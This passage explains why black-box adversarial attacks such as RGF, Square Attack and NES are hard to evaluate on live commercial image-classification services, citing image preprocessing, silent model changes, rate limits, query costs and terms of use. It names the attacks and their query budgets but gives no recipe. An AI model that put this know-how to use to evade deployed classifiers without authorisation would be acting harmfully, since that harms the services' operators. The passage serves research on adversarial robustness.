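A successful live attack proves that a working perturbation exists and survives the service's image processing. A failure is much harder to interpret because the service may resize or compress the image before classifying it, and neither the attacker nor the reader knows how. Rounding to 8 bits would erase RGF's usual probes, though not Square Attack's squares, so RGF could fail on a live service for a reason unrelated to its gradient estimates. Without the weights, a researcher also can't measure how well an estimate matches the true gradient, which makes it hard to tell a slow run from a stuck one.

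The model behind a live service can change without notice. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision that needed about 400 queries in January 2019 with changes of up to 5%. The paper reports a large difference in the attack's efficiency by May, and its example from that month used changes of up to 10%. Nobody can rerun the January test as they could a test on a downloadable model such as ResNet-50.

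Rate limits add to the difficulty. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 queries per minute on its free tier and 10 per second by default on its paid tiers. A run of 10,000 queries would take over eight hours on the free tier and 17 minutes at the default paid rate. The median label-only NES attack, which uses 2.7 million queries, would take 94 days on the free tier and three days at the default paid rate.

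Papers usually give price as the reason for their small samples, and it is still substantial. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) puts 121 image queries at $0.154 for GPT-5 and $0.213 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about $13 to $18 for 10,000. But most runs end well before 10,000 queries. RGF, the Bandit attack and Square Attack would together use about 3,500 queries per image on a live service that was as easy to attack as Inception-v3 under l-infinity, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. Comparing all three on 100 images would then take about 350,000 queries, or about $850 at Clarifai's 2018 price and ten hours at 10 queries per second.

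Besides costing money, tests on live services may break a service's terms of use, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They kept their own queries to the minimum they needed.
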